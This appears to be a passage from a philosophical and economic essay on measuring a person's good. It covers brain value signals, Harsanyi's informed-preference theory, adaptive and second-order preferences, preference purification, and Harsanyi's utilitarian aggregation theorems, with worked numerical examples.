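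Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options was more likely to win them something, and which of two others was less likely to lose them something. When they later had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to pick the losing option. We would expect this if they had learned to prefer that option to the one it was first paired with, without learning its value. A defender of value signals could reply that people do learn values, but only relative to the alternatives available at the time. On either explanation, what people had learned led them to choose the worse option, so a brain signal that matched what they had learned would be a poor guide to their welfare.

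A valuable option also attracts attention, causes excitement and makes an animal move faster, so a cell in the orbitofrontal cortex that tracks any of these will seem to track value. Hayden and Niv add that most cells there show no relation to value, and that some of the others may just respond to particular juices or pictures. They suggest a stricter test that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried. If cells represent value on a common scale, two new pictures that each signal 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as a single picture that signals 0.2 ml.

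Defenders of value signals can point to experiments that changed what the animals wanted. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) let monkeys drink until they began to tire of some rewards more than others. The responses of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex changed along with the monkeys' choices. A cell that responded only to which juice was on offer shouldn't have changed its response. But a monkey that is tired of a juice presumably also pays it less attention, which might explain the change instead.

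Activity in this region also appears to affect choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) found that weak electrical stimulation disrupted monkeys' comparisons between juices without altering the values of the offers. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020), switching off a similar region made mice's choices erratic.

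These experiments count against the idea that the activity is only a by-product of choice, but a region can affect choices without storing values. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. They describe an alternative view, that the region represents how a situation works and which events are likely to follow from others. Damage to such a representation could also make choices erratic.

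Padoa-Schioppa (2013), in *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions*, found that monkeys' close decisions between two juices did not follow chance fluctuations in the activity of the cells for each juice. This doesn't fit the simplest version of his theory. If a monkey chooses by comparing the values of the two offers, a chance increase in the activity of the cells for juice A should tip a close decision towards A. The fluctuations may cancel out across many cells, or something later in the process may settle close decisions.

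It is also uncertain how far the monkey results apply to people. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, notes that the human studies mostly find value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which belongs to a different network from the orbitofrontal cortex and has few connections with it. Other areas also carry value signals, and when options differ in the physical effort they require, another region seems to combine information about effort and benefits.

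Hayden and Niv seem right that choosing doesn't require a common scale. But the juice experiments are good evidence that the activity of some brain cells tracks the trade-offs an animal makes, at least in a long and repetitive task with two drinks. They are much weaker evidence that a person's brain places cigarettes, friendship and clean beaches on a single scale.

### Subjective value and desire

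Many neuroeconomists define subjective value so that it can't diverge from choice for long. Hartner reports the definition as the average firing rate of certain groups of cells that predict what someone chooses, allowing for some randomness. Subjective value is proportional to expected utility when expected utility theory predicts a person's choices. If the person violates the theory's axioms, as many people do in Allais's puzzle, subjective value still follows their choices.

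Hartner argues that our ordinary concept of desire doesn't fit the neuroscience of value. If a desire is a subjective value, we have some desire for every option, including those we reject, so the Humean claim that all action requires desire is true but trivial. If a desire is a utility, the Allais paradox shows that desires don't always predict choices.

The first point seems unfair to Humeans, who have always allowed that we can want several things at once and act on the strongest desire. But Hartner is right that the scientific concept came from economics and was never meant to capture everything we mean by "desire". So we can't assume that a neuroscientist who measures subjective value has measured what philosophers mean by the word.

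Gul and Pesendorfer, who defend "mindless economics", would ignore the brain altogether. They argue that brain scans can't refute an economic model because the model makes no claims about the brain. This is true of a model that only summarises choices. But if someone claims that people choose *by* comparing values, evidence about how they choose is relevant.

Dietrich and List reject both this view and the opposite view that economists should explain choices by brain processes instead of mental states. They accept brain scans as evidence, but they think we need the concepts of preference and belief to explain what people do. In their example, Franz leaves his office for a café because he wants coffee and believes there is none in the office. Suppose a colleague joins him for the same reasons, but her brain activity differs considerably from his in its details. If we described only how their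 neurons fired, we would miss the reasons they share and the fact that both would probably have stayed if the office had a coffee machine.

### From a signal to a person's good

Someone who hopes to base claims about welfare on brain signals might argue as follows:

1. A certain kind of brain activity measures how much a person values each option.
2. The more she values an option, the better it is for her.
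3. So the more of this activity an option produces, the better it is for her.

The experiments bear only on the first premise. Ron is a counterexample to the second, since we would expect his brain to respond strongly to the useless medicine he asked for. A perfect scanner would show us his actual preference, but we need to know what he would prefer if he were informed.

We could try to avoid this by using only signals from well-informed people. But we would then be relying on a theory of which preferences count, and brain scans can't provide one. Fumagalli (2018) argues in *(F)utility Exposed* that brain-based measures of utility face severe problems, and that they wouldn't be a good basis for decision theory even if those problems were solved.

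Brain signals may be unable to overrule a person's choices as evidence of what that person values, because researchers identify the signals by their fit with choices or ratings. If a signal stopped fitting them, researchers would usually conclude that they had found the wrong signal. Hayden and Niv call a version of this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". To distinguish cells that track value from cells that track preference, we would have to observe a case where the two differ, but we have no independent measure of value with which to identify one.

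One might reply that the same problem arose with thermometers. People first checked them against their own sense of hot and cold, then came to trust them more than that sense. For example, a cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but we accept the thermometer reading that its temperature has hardly changed. Perhaps we could similarly check a brain signal of value against clear cases, then use it to correct our judgments in doubtful ones.

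This seems right for small errors. Suppose someone has picked tea over coffee a hundred times, and her brain activity has predicted it every time. If she presses the button for coffee while the signal still predicts tea, she may well have pressed the wrong button. But here we are correcting one choice by appeal to her many others. To overrule the whole pattern, we would need the kind of evidence that made thermometers trustworthy. Different liquids and gases gave roughly matching readings, and a theory of heat explained why. Measures of value don't agree like this. A rat can want something without liking it, and a monkey's brain response to a juice falls as it drinks.

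When signals conflict, looking for another signal to select among them doesn't help. A signal that always matched what Jack does would favour smoking, and one that matched what he says he wants would favour quitting. We would still have to decide which signal is the better guide to his good. *The futile search for true utility* (2013) similarly distinguishes several notions of utility and doubts that economists should base their analyses on a neural one.

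Brain evidence can still matter once we have a view about what is good for people. If we think Jack's enjoyment matters and his cravings don't, evidence that he now smokes almost entirely from craving would be a reason to give his purchases less weight. The same evidence would be irrelevant to someone who thinks Jack is always better off with whatever he chooses.

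## Which motivations count towards a person's good

To judge whether quitting smoking would be good for Jack, we would have to decide which of his motivations count towards his good, even if we had a complete record of his purchases, statements and brain activity. Harsanyi would leave out preferences that rest on mistakes or are not really the person's own.

### Informed and spurious preferences

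Ron's *actual* preference is for the useless medicine B, but his *informed* preference is for medicine A. A chemist who wants to predict what Ron will order needs to know his actual preference. Harsanyi thinks that for ethics and judging economic policies, utilities should represent informed preferences.

These preferences still have to be the person's own. Harsanyi thinks it would be wrong to ask a competent adult to live by our values instead of hers, and he can't imagine an argument that would show our values to be a better measure of her interests. In his example, Peter, a gifted young man who could become a mathematician or a historian, chooses history. If Peter has overestimated his talent for history or his chances of getting a job, we may be right to say he chose badly. But if he doesn't care which subject is nobler, we can't say so just because we think mathematics is.

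*Spurious* preferences are those that a person only seems to have. Harsanyi's examples include a neurotic who compulsively washes his hands and someone who pretends to have a fashionable taste until he believes he has it.

Spurious preferences are hard to distinguish from merely strange ones. John Rawls imagined a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. Harsanyi attributes this to a psychological disturbance, because he thinks this explanation becomes more likely the more pointless a behaviour seems. But suppose the man is calm, knows his alternatives, and doesn't want to stop. If we still call his preference spurious because counting grass is pointless, we are judging him by our own values, which Harsanyi wouldn't allow in Peter's case. To be consistent, Harsanyi should accept that counting grass is good for this man.

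It also matters whose information we use. A doctor working out what Ron would prefer if he were informed must use her own beliefs about medicine, which may be wrong. If Ron works it out himself, he will use his own beliefs and conclude that his informed preference is for B, the medicine he already wants. So the idea of informed preference is mainly useful to other people, who might use it as an excuse to interfere. Harsanyi would allow society to prevent self-harm by force only if the damage would be utterly intolerable or would seriously hurt innocent bystanders. He is more willing to let us refuse help. He thinks we needn't buy an alcoholic another drink, although we have no right to stop him from buying one.

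### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a psychological test of whether a desire is rational. Over time, a person repeatedly imagines, as vividly as she can, what would happen if she satisfied the desire and what would happen if she didn't. The desire is rational if she would still have it afterwards. Brandt called this procedure *cognitive psychotherapy*.

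Harsanyi objects that an addict's craving might also survive Brandt's test, even though the addict may have concluded that he would be much better off without it. Harsanyi asks why the addict should defer to this procedure when he could follow his own judgement and try medication or hypnosis. Brandt could answer that the addict's wish to quit would also survive, and that the addict has to weigh the two desires. But then the addict needs a ranking of them, and picturing the facts may not give him one.

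The test can also eliminate harmless desires. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that if we vividly pictured what was happening in other people's digestive systems, we might no longer want to eat with them, but that wouldn't show that dinner with friends was bad for us.

In Peter Railton's 1986 account, your good is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want *you* to want, given your actual situation. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Nor does he know that milk will make him feel worse and that clear fluids would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

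Railton asks what the adviser would want for Lonnie, not what the adviser would want for himself, because the two have different needs. For example, someone who knows everything about Rome doesn't need a guidebook, but he would still advise an ignorant tourist to buy one.

James Griffin raised a similar difficulty about a man who doesn't like caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. If we go by the tastes he would have after training, we will wrongly conclude that he would enjoy caviar tonight. Harsanyi answers that we should describe the options more fully, as we did with Maurice's holidays. The man's informed preferences include a strong liking for caviar eaten with a trained palate, but none for caviar with an untrained one. This seems to solve the problem, though the man still has to decide whether the training is worth the trouble.

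Railton also required that whatever is good for a person be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. He called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" (quoted in Raibley 2013, *Values, Agency, and Welfare*). The requirement counts against theories on which knowledge or achievement benefits people even if they could never care about it.

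### Can one mind compare every life?

To rank all the lives a person could lead, the adviser would need to know what each is like. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that one mind may be unable to do this. Sometimes we can find out what a life is like only by living it, and for some people the experience of an Amish life includes not knowing much about the alternatives. Nobody could have that experience while remembering ten years as a nightclub singer. Even if the adviser lived each life in turn, forgot it before starting the next, and got all her memories back at the end, she would then be judging the sheltered life as someone who is no longer sheltered.

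Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people's personalities affect how they respond to the facts. A shy person and a bold one might both know exactly what it is like to perform on stage, but only the bold one might find it appealing. An adviser who could appreciate every life would need traits that no single person can combine. If we gave her a personality unlike the shy person's, it would be unclear why the shy person should listen to her. Sobel had a related worry that such an adviser might see our ordinary lives as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

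A person's preferences also change with age. Raibley asks whether we should consult the informed preferences she would have at 18, at 50 or at 85, since these could differ even if she had the same information. Harsanyi would measure her utility at any time by the preferences she has then. Suppose a man saves nothing at 25 because he hardly cares about his old age, and at 70 he regrets it. On Harsanyi's measure, he may be doing well at 25 and badly at 70, but we can't tell from this whether he should have saved.

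These are good objections to the idea that everyone already has a complete and exact ranking of possible lives, but most decisions don't require one. Ron only needs to know which medicine works. Harsanyi asks only for relevant information, and he suggests two ways to estimate what someone would prefer if she had it. She would presumably choose an option if she knew that it was better by her own standards and had no significant drawbacks. We can also look at what well-informed people enjoy, and allow for ways in which she differs from them. Neither method would be much help to someone choosing between a monastery and a family, which is the kind of decision for which we would most like an ideal adviser.

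### Does the adviser know what is good?

An ideal adviser would presumably have reasons for her advice. If she recommends friendship because she sees that it is good for us, it was good for us before she recommended it. Scanlon objects to preference theories on similar grounds, since he holds that we desire friendship because it is good for us. He thinks a person's well-being depends on the *substantive goods* available to her, such as friendship, knowledge and the enjoyment of beauty.

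Harsanyi agrees that, impulses aside, we desire things because we think they will be good for us, but he asks how we know they will be. With friendship, we know from our own or other people's experience that friends satisfy our need for company and support. The value of a particular friendship also depends on our own interests, and even a very fine person will be of little value to us as a friend if we have no interests in common.

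Harsanyi adds that Scanlon admits he can't explain what makes his substantive goods valuable. Harsanyi thinks they are valuable because we share basic desires for them. He also complains that we can't tell from a list of goods which of two assortments is better, or how far this depends on a person's attitudes.

Scanlon and Harsanyi both seem to be partly right. A woman who visits a sick friend is usually thinking about her friend and not about her own desires, so Scanlon describes her deliberation well. Harsanyi is explaining why people care about friendship at all. They disagree most clearly about someone like a contented hermit who understands what friendship is and doesn't want it. Scanlon can say that the hermit is missing something good, but Harsanyi has to deny this unless the hermit is mistaken about the facts.

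### Grapes out of reach

People can stop wanting things because they can't get them, and philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of actual preferences, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. Harsanyi can reply that the fox is wrong about the grapes and that his informed preference is to eat them. But people can also lose a desire in this way without having any false beliefs.

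Martha Nussbaum gives examples of both kinds in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In a dry region of southern India, she met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not been angry about this until a government programme taught them about their situation. Information changed what these women wanted, so their case fits Harsanyi's theory. Jayamma's case is harder for the theory to explain. For decades she carried bricks on her head at a kiln while men moved on to lighter, better-paid work. She knew this but seems to have accepted it as the way things were.

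Amartya Sen cites a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, though the widows were probably no healthier. The respondents were describing their health, not their preferences, but their answers suggest how little some people come to expect.

Elster would discount preferences that adapt through a process the person doesn't control. He contrasts such adaptation with *character planning*, in which someone deliberately changes what she wants. For example, a man who can no longer walk might set out to develop a love of chess. According to Elster, people who plan their characters tend to think better of what they can have, whereas people like the fox in Aesop's fable think worse of what they can't. However, most people who get over a lost love don't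 plan to, and we wouldn't discount their new contentment.

A better test may be to offer people what they have stopped hoping for. Bernheim notes that people who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. They have adapted to their condition but still prefer not to have it. If Jayamma would have taken the lighter work as soon as someone offered it, she still preferred it and had only stopped expecting to get it.

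Some people might refuse the offer even with full information. Nussbaum would still say they should have the opportunity. She lists things every person should be *able* to do, such as eat adequately, but leaves people free to decline them, so someone with plenty of food may choose to fast. Harsanyi would object to using such a list to measure a person's good. But he could agree that it is a sensible basis for policy, because we often can't tell what deprived people want until they have a real choice.

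### Sympathy and commitment

A person can have informed, genuine preferences that don't seem to be about her own good, such as a wish that a sick stranger she met on a train will recover. Harsanyi suspects that we needn't exclude these from her utility, since a sensible person will give them very low priority anyway. This is doubtful, because some sensible people devote their lives to causes whose success they will never see. Raibley discusses theories on which people benefit only when they achieve what they value through their own activity and know that they have. On these theories, a doctor who cures the stranger might benefit, but the person who only wished for the recovery would not.

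In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about others. If the thought of torture makes you feel sick and you try to stop the torture, you are acting from *sympathy*, and you will feel better if you succeed. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from *commitment*.

Sen illustrates the difference between acting from sympathy and acting from politeness with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because he has the apple he wanted. This would be a good reply if the first boy would have chosen the small apple from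 sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend with the large one. But his annoyance suggests that he would have chosen it out of politeness, even though the large apple would have been better for him.

If commitments affect what people choose, we can't infer their welfare from their choices. Hausman can still say that the boy *prefers* to take the small apple, because Hausman counts everything the boy thinks relevant as part of the boy's preference. But a preference in this sense doesn't measure the boy's own good.

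Sen concluded that one ranking can't represent a person's choices, her welfare and her moral views all at once, and he called someone with only one ranking for every purpose a "rational fool". He suggested representing a person's morality as a ranking of possible rankings. For example, a woman might rank steak first, then fish, then lentils, yet think it would be best if she had the reverse ranking, and second best if she at least put fish first.

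### Preferring to prefer

The woman who wishes she liked lentils more than steak has a *second-order preference*, a preference about which preferences to have. People also have preferences about what others prefer. *Preference over preferences* gives the example of parents who wish their child preferred homework to television.

Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974) discusses second-order preferences, using the example of a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to prefer abstaining. These preferences are consistent in Jeffrey's theory, even though the preference the smoker wants would lead him to do what he now doesn't want to do. The theory lets us assign a value to any proposition, including one about our own preferences. Suppose the smoker values smoking at 5, and abstaining at only 3 because he would have to fight his craving.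 If he preferred abstaining, he would have no craving to fight, and he values that situation at 10. So he prefers smoking to abstaining, but would rather have the opposite preference.

David Lewis argued in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that to *value* something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict may desire his high but hate himself for desiring it, and wish the desire would go away. On Lewis's view, he doesn't value the high. Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, that is, after imagining it as fully as possible. He allowed that people might still differ in what they would value, so "we" may have to mean people like the speaker.

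Someone can want to desire something without valuing it. Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 work made second-order desires a common topic in philosophy, imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he surely doesn't value it. Lewis could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means, and that valuing something requires wanting to desire it for its own sake.

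It is less clear why a second-order desire should prevail when it conflicts with a first-order one. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. If higher-order desires always won, a third-order desire could overrule the second-order one. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, think that a weak preference about one's own preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong one about something else.

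A gay man who grew up among people who despise homosexuality may wish he didn't desire men, just as Jack wishes he didn't crave cigarettes. Their desires have the same structure, but most of us would side with Jack's second-order desire and against the gay man's, because Jack's rests on facts about his health, while the gay man's may rest only on his neighbours' contempt. So the reasons behind a second-order desire seem to matter more than the fact that it is second-order.

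Raibley has a related worry about theories that base welfare on what people value. On these theories, to value something, a person must desire it, identify with that desire as part of who she is and wants to be, and treat it as a reason to act. But someone might identify completely with her career and not at all with her need for sleep and company. Raibley proposes that a person's values should fit her drives and emotional responses, so that neither always overrides the other.

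Second-order preferences also affect what we count as an informed preference. Franklin and colleagues argue that when we ask what someone would want after calm and rational reflection, we rely on a preference for that kind of reflection. They add that she may feel her true preferences emerge when she is emotional. The same issue arises for Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

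### The rational agent inside

Some economists have tried to use informed preferences in public policy. Suppose people in a cafeteria tend to choose whichever food is at the front of the counter. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein advise the manager to arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". By this they seem to mean the choices customers would make if they had complete information, paid full attention, and had unlimited intelligence and self-control. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to reconstruct such choices *preference purification*.

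Sometimes it is easy to identify a choice as a mistake. When two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a household that signs up with the more expensive one has presumably chosen wrongly. A 1990 experiment is harder to interpret. Researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Being told that the mug is already yours is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but Infante and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

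Infante and colleagues think that people who try to purify preferences imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, whose wishes our faulty psychology distorts. They argue against this by comparing an ordinary man called Joe with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but has all available information and never makes an error of attention, reasoning or self-control. Joe chooses cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would benefit his health, but these facts may not settle which is better overall, and he still feels drawn to whichever is in front. They argue that he would break no rule of reasoning by taking it. If so, we can't find out what Joe "really" prefers by removing his mistakes.

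If we insist that a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner might have to invent one, and we couldn't tell from anything about Joe which one he would invent. Infante and colleagues find a similar problem in the statistician Leonard Savage's response to Allais's puzzle. Savage at first took the certain fortune in the first choice and the less likely but larger prize in the second, which broke his own axioms. He then pictured the gambles as 100 numbered lottery tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 mattered, and those 11 offered the same two options in both choices. He asked himself which option he preferred on those 11 tickets alone, and changed his second answer. But he could also have become consistent by changing his first answer, so his reflection doesn't prove that he had preferred the smaller prize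 all along.

Bernheim agrees that true preferences may be a fiction. He thinks we usually weigh the aspects of our experience against each other only when we have to make a choice or answer a question, and that we may do it differently each time. But he thinks we can still identify some mistakes. Suppose Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers the yellow box as containing bananas, but it contains pears, and the red box contains apples. Her judgement about the boxes is *indirect*, because she cares about them only for the fruit. Her judgement about the fruit is *direct*. Bernheim would overrule indirect judgements that rest on a misunderstanding, but not direct ones.

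If Norma understands her options and still chooses inconsistently, Bernheim accepts the ambiguity. Suppose she would sell a mug for no less than $7.12, but would choose $3.12 over a mug she didn't yet own. He would conclude only that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her, which doesn't require assuming there is a rational agent inside her.

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, concedes this last point in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, but he doubts that we can separate facts from values so neatly. He discusses an experiment in which Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value the same investment under two descriptions. For example, investing $100 at 7.2 per cent a year for ten years is the same as paying $100 now to receive $200 in ten years. If someone didn't understand compound interest, the researchers trusted her valuation of the second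 description. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and that neither is more correct.

If she added up ten payments of $7.20 and expected to get $172, she had a false belief about the money, and Bernheim is right to discount her answer. If she had no sum in mind and just thought 7.2 per cent sounded good, it is less clear that she had a belief to correct. We could find out by asking her what she expected to receive.

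Others defend purification without the inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, explains it in terms of structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. On this kind of view, purified preferences are the ones a person *ought* to have. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that this still doesn't provide a precise measure of the person's welfare. Suppose a woman is choosing between a small, tasteful flat near her work and a large, tacky one near the countryside. She would pick the small flat after a bad commute, but the large one after seeing pictures of nature in the estate agent's office. Even if reason requires her to settle on one ranking, it may not determine which one, and her desires may not either.

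Thoma thinks economists who fill such gaps tend to rely on their own values. In the cafeteria, for instance, they usually assume that customers really prefer the healthier food. This may be a good policy, but it doesn't follow from the customers' preferences. Her argument seems right, and it supports Bernheim's approach, which can leave the two flats unranked.

### Opportunity instead of preference

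Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, proposed that we judge economic arrangements by people's opportunities rather than their welfare, whether or not their preferences are coherent. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You don't know whether at 80 you will want to go on a cruise, pay for care or leave your money to stray dogs, but you can already see that a larger pension would be better for you than a smaller one. Sugden is addressing citizens deciding what they want from markets and governments, rather than a planner who wants to do people good. He thinks these citizens may want to keep their options even if they know their choices are sometimes inconsistent.

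This works well for pensions because a larger pension lets you do everything a smaller one would. It works less well when each option opens up opportunities that the other lacks, as in the choice between staying in a poor democracy and emigrating to a richer country without political freedom. To say which offers more opportunity, we have to decide how much the different opportunities matter. Some people also want fewer options. Jack, for example, might be glad if every shop in town refused to sell him cigarettes. *Taking psychology seriously* likewise calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction, but objects that he takes too little from psychology.

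We also can't offer opportunities to an unconscious patient, so a doctor has to choose the treatment. The patient's earlier answers to questions about health risks may contradict each other. Some economists have proposed correcting such answers with a formula that removes common distortions in how people respond to probabilities and losses. Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor might reasonably use this method to construct a consistent set of preferences, as long as she doesn't claim that the patient had them all along.

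## Adding up preferences, and which ones to leave out

A doctor with one patient only has to decide what is best for that patient. If she has two patients and one dose of medicine, she must also weigh one person's good against the other's. Utilitarians tell her to add up what each would gain. But Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the early utilitarians gave almost no reason for simply adding gains rather than giving extra weight to whoever is worse off. Harsanyi tried to use expected utility theory to supply one.

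### Two people and some fruit

Harsanyi's argument has three premises. The first is that each person's preferences obey the four axioms. The second is that the moral ranking, meaning somebody's judgements about which prospects are better overall, obeys them too. The third is that the moral ranking respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is better. It follows that moral value is a weighted sum of people's utilities, a result known as Harsanyi's *aggregation theorem*.

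Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people sharing fruit, and we can follow their proof with numbers. Clara and Dan both like bananas best and coconuts least. If a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1, Clara's utility for an apple is 0.8 and Dan's utility for a strawberry is 0.5. On the moral scale, giving both people coconuts is worth 0 and giving both bananas is worth 1. Suppose the person making the moral judgement compares other allocations with a gamble in which both people get bananas or both get coconuts. This person thinks giving Clara a banana and Dan a coconut is as good as the gamble with a 40 per cent chance of bananas, and giving Clara a coconut and Dan a banana is as good as the gamble with a 60 per cent chance of bananas. We want to know the moral value of giving Clara an apple and Dan a strawberry.

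Suppose Clara gets an apple and Dan gets a coconut. Clara is indifferent between the apple and an 80 per cent chance of a banana (otherwise a coconut), and Dan gets a coconut either way. Neither prefers one prospect to the other, so by unanimity the two are equally good. The second is an 80 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.4, so both have a moral value of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Dan and a coconut for Clara is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

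Now compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint toss | Apple for Clara, strawberry for Dan | Two coconuts |
| Separate toss | Apple for Clara, coconut for Dan | Coconut for Clara, strawberry for Dan |

Under both tosses, Clara has an even chance of an apple and Dan has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent, so the tosses are equally good. The separate toss is worth the average of 0.32 and 0.3, which is 0.31. The joint toss is worth half the value we are looking for, because two coconuts are worth 0. So an apple for Clara and a strawberry for Dan is worth 0.62, which equals

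0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5.

This is the sum of their utilities, with a weight of 0.4 for Clara and 0.6 for Dan.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Giving Clara a weight of 0.999 and Dan 0.001 would satisfy all three premises. Kaneko and Nzitat (2007), in *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi's Preference Utilitarianism*, add that some weights could be zero or negative if, as Harsanyi first did, we require the moral ranking to follow people only when they are all indifferent. Equal weights require a further premise of impartiality, such as that it makes no moral difference which person has which level of welfare. This premise assumes that we can compare Clara's welfare with Dan's.

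An egalitarian may object that the joint toss is better, even though each person's chances are the same, because inequality is bad in itself. With the joint toss, Clara and Dan are lucky or unlucky together, while the separate toss always leaves one of them better off than the other. We could reply that each will resent being worse off than the other, in which case they won't be indifferent between the tosses. But if inequality can be bad without being bad *for* anyone, we have to give up the unanimity premise.

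Unanimity is also less persuasive when people agree only because they have different beliefs, like the farmers who each expected the river to flood the other side of the valley. We can avoid that problem by replacing "prefers" with "is better for", as Broome does, but then we need to know what is good for people before we can use the theorem.

### Not knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had published another argument two years earlier, in 1953, using a distinction that he explains in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. A millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because it has made him rich is expressing a *personal preference*. To form a *moral preference*, he would have to choose between the two systems as if he had an equal chance of ending up in any position in society. He needn't forget that he is a millionaire, but he has to try to disregard it.

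If there are n positions with utilities U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ, the expected utility of living in the society is

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

A rational person who doesn't know which position he will have should therefore prefer the society with the highest average utility. This is the *impartial-observer theorem*. Suppose one society has positions worth 10, 6 and 2, and another has three positions worth 5 each. The averages are 6 and 5, so Harsanyi prefers the first. John Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment, would compare the worst positions and prefer the second. Harsanyi calls Rawls's rule irrational because under it a tiny loss to the worst-off outweighs any gain to everyone else. For example, it would rank three positions worth 5 each above two worth 1,000 each and one worth 4.9.

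Most people aren't completely selfish, but their personal preferences favour themselves, their families and their friends. Their moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight, but may have little influence on what they do from day to day. Harsanyi thinks that people's moral preferences would coincide if they agreed about the facts and about how to compare one person's utility with another's. Kaneko and Nzitat are less optimistic, because an ordinary person knows little about strangers and may think mainly of relatives and neighbours. They therefore distinguish each person's ethical preferences from the preferences of society as a whole, which someone would still have to construct.

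Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, argues that Harsanyi's argument goes from impartiality to ignorance and then to equal chances, and that neither step is logically compelling. If I have no idea which position I will occupy, it doesn't follow that I am equally likely to occupy each one. Harsanyi could reply that the equal chances represent equal concern for everyone instead of ignorance. But Mongin thinks the argument is less interesting if we assume equal treatment at the start, since it was supposed to show how much we can derive from ignorance alone.

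It also matters what the observer doesn't know. The economist William Vickrey, who had suggested a similar idea in 1945, later imagined an immigrant who doesn't know what income he will have in his new country but keeps his own tastes. Harsanyi's observer would take on the other person's tastes as well. *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond, 2013) illustrates the difference with a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fan who are going to a match together. Harsanyi's observer has to compare being the cricket enthusiast at a baseball game with being the baseball fan at a cricket match. An observer who kept his own tastes would learn only which sport he himself would rather watch.

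### Is it welfare that we are adding?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, while Harsanyi's theorems add up utilities derived from preferences between gambles, and the two may differ. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her welfare, and that we give everyone equal weight:

| Welfare of two people | Total welfare | Total utility |
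|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 2.24 + 2.24 ≈ 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 + 0 ≈ 3.16 |

A utilitarian should be indifferent between these outcomes, but the first has more total utility, so it is better according to Harsanyi's theorem. The second person's loss weighs so heavily on this scale that the first person would need 20 units of welfare to make up for it. This is a form of *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off a person is.

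According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), Sen called the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it, and that those who relied on utilitarianism made little effort to answer it. Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) made the criticism better known.

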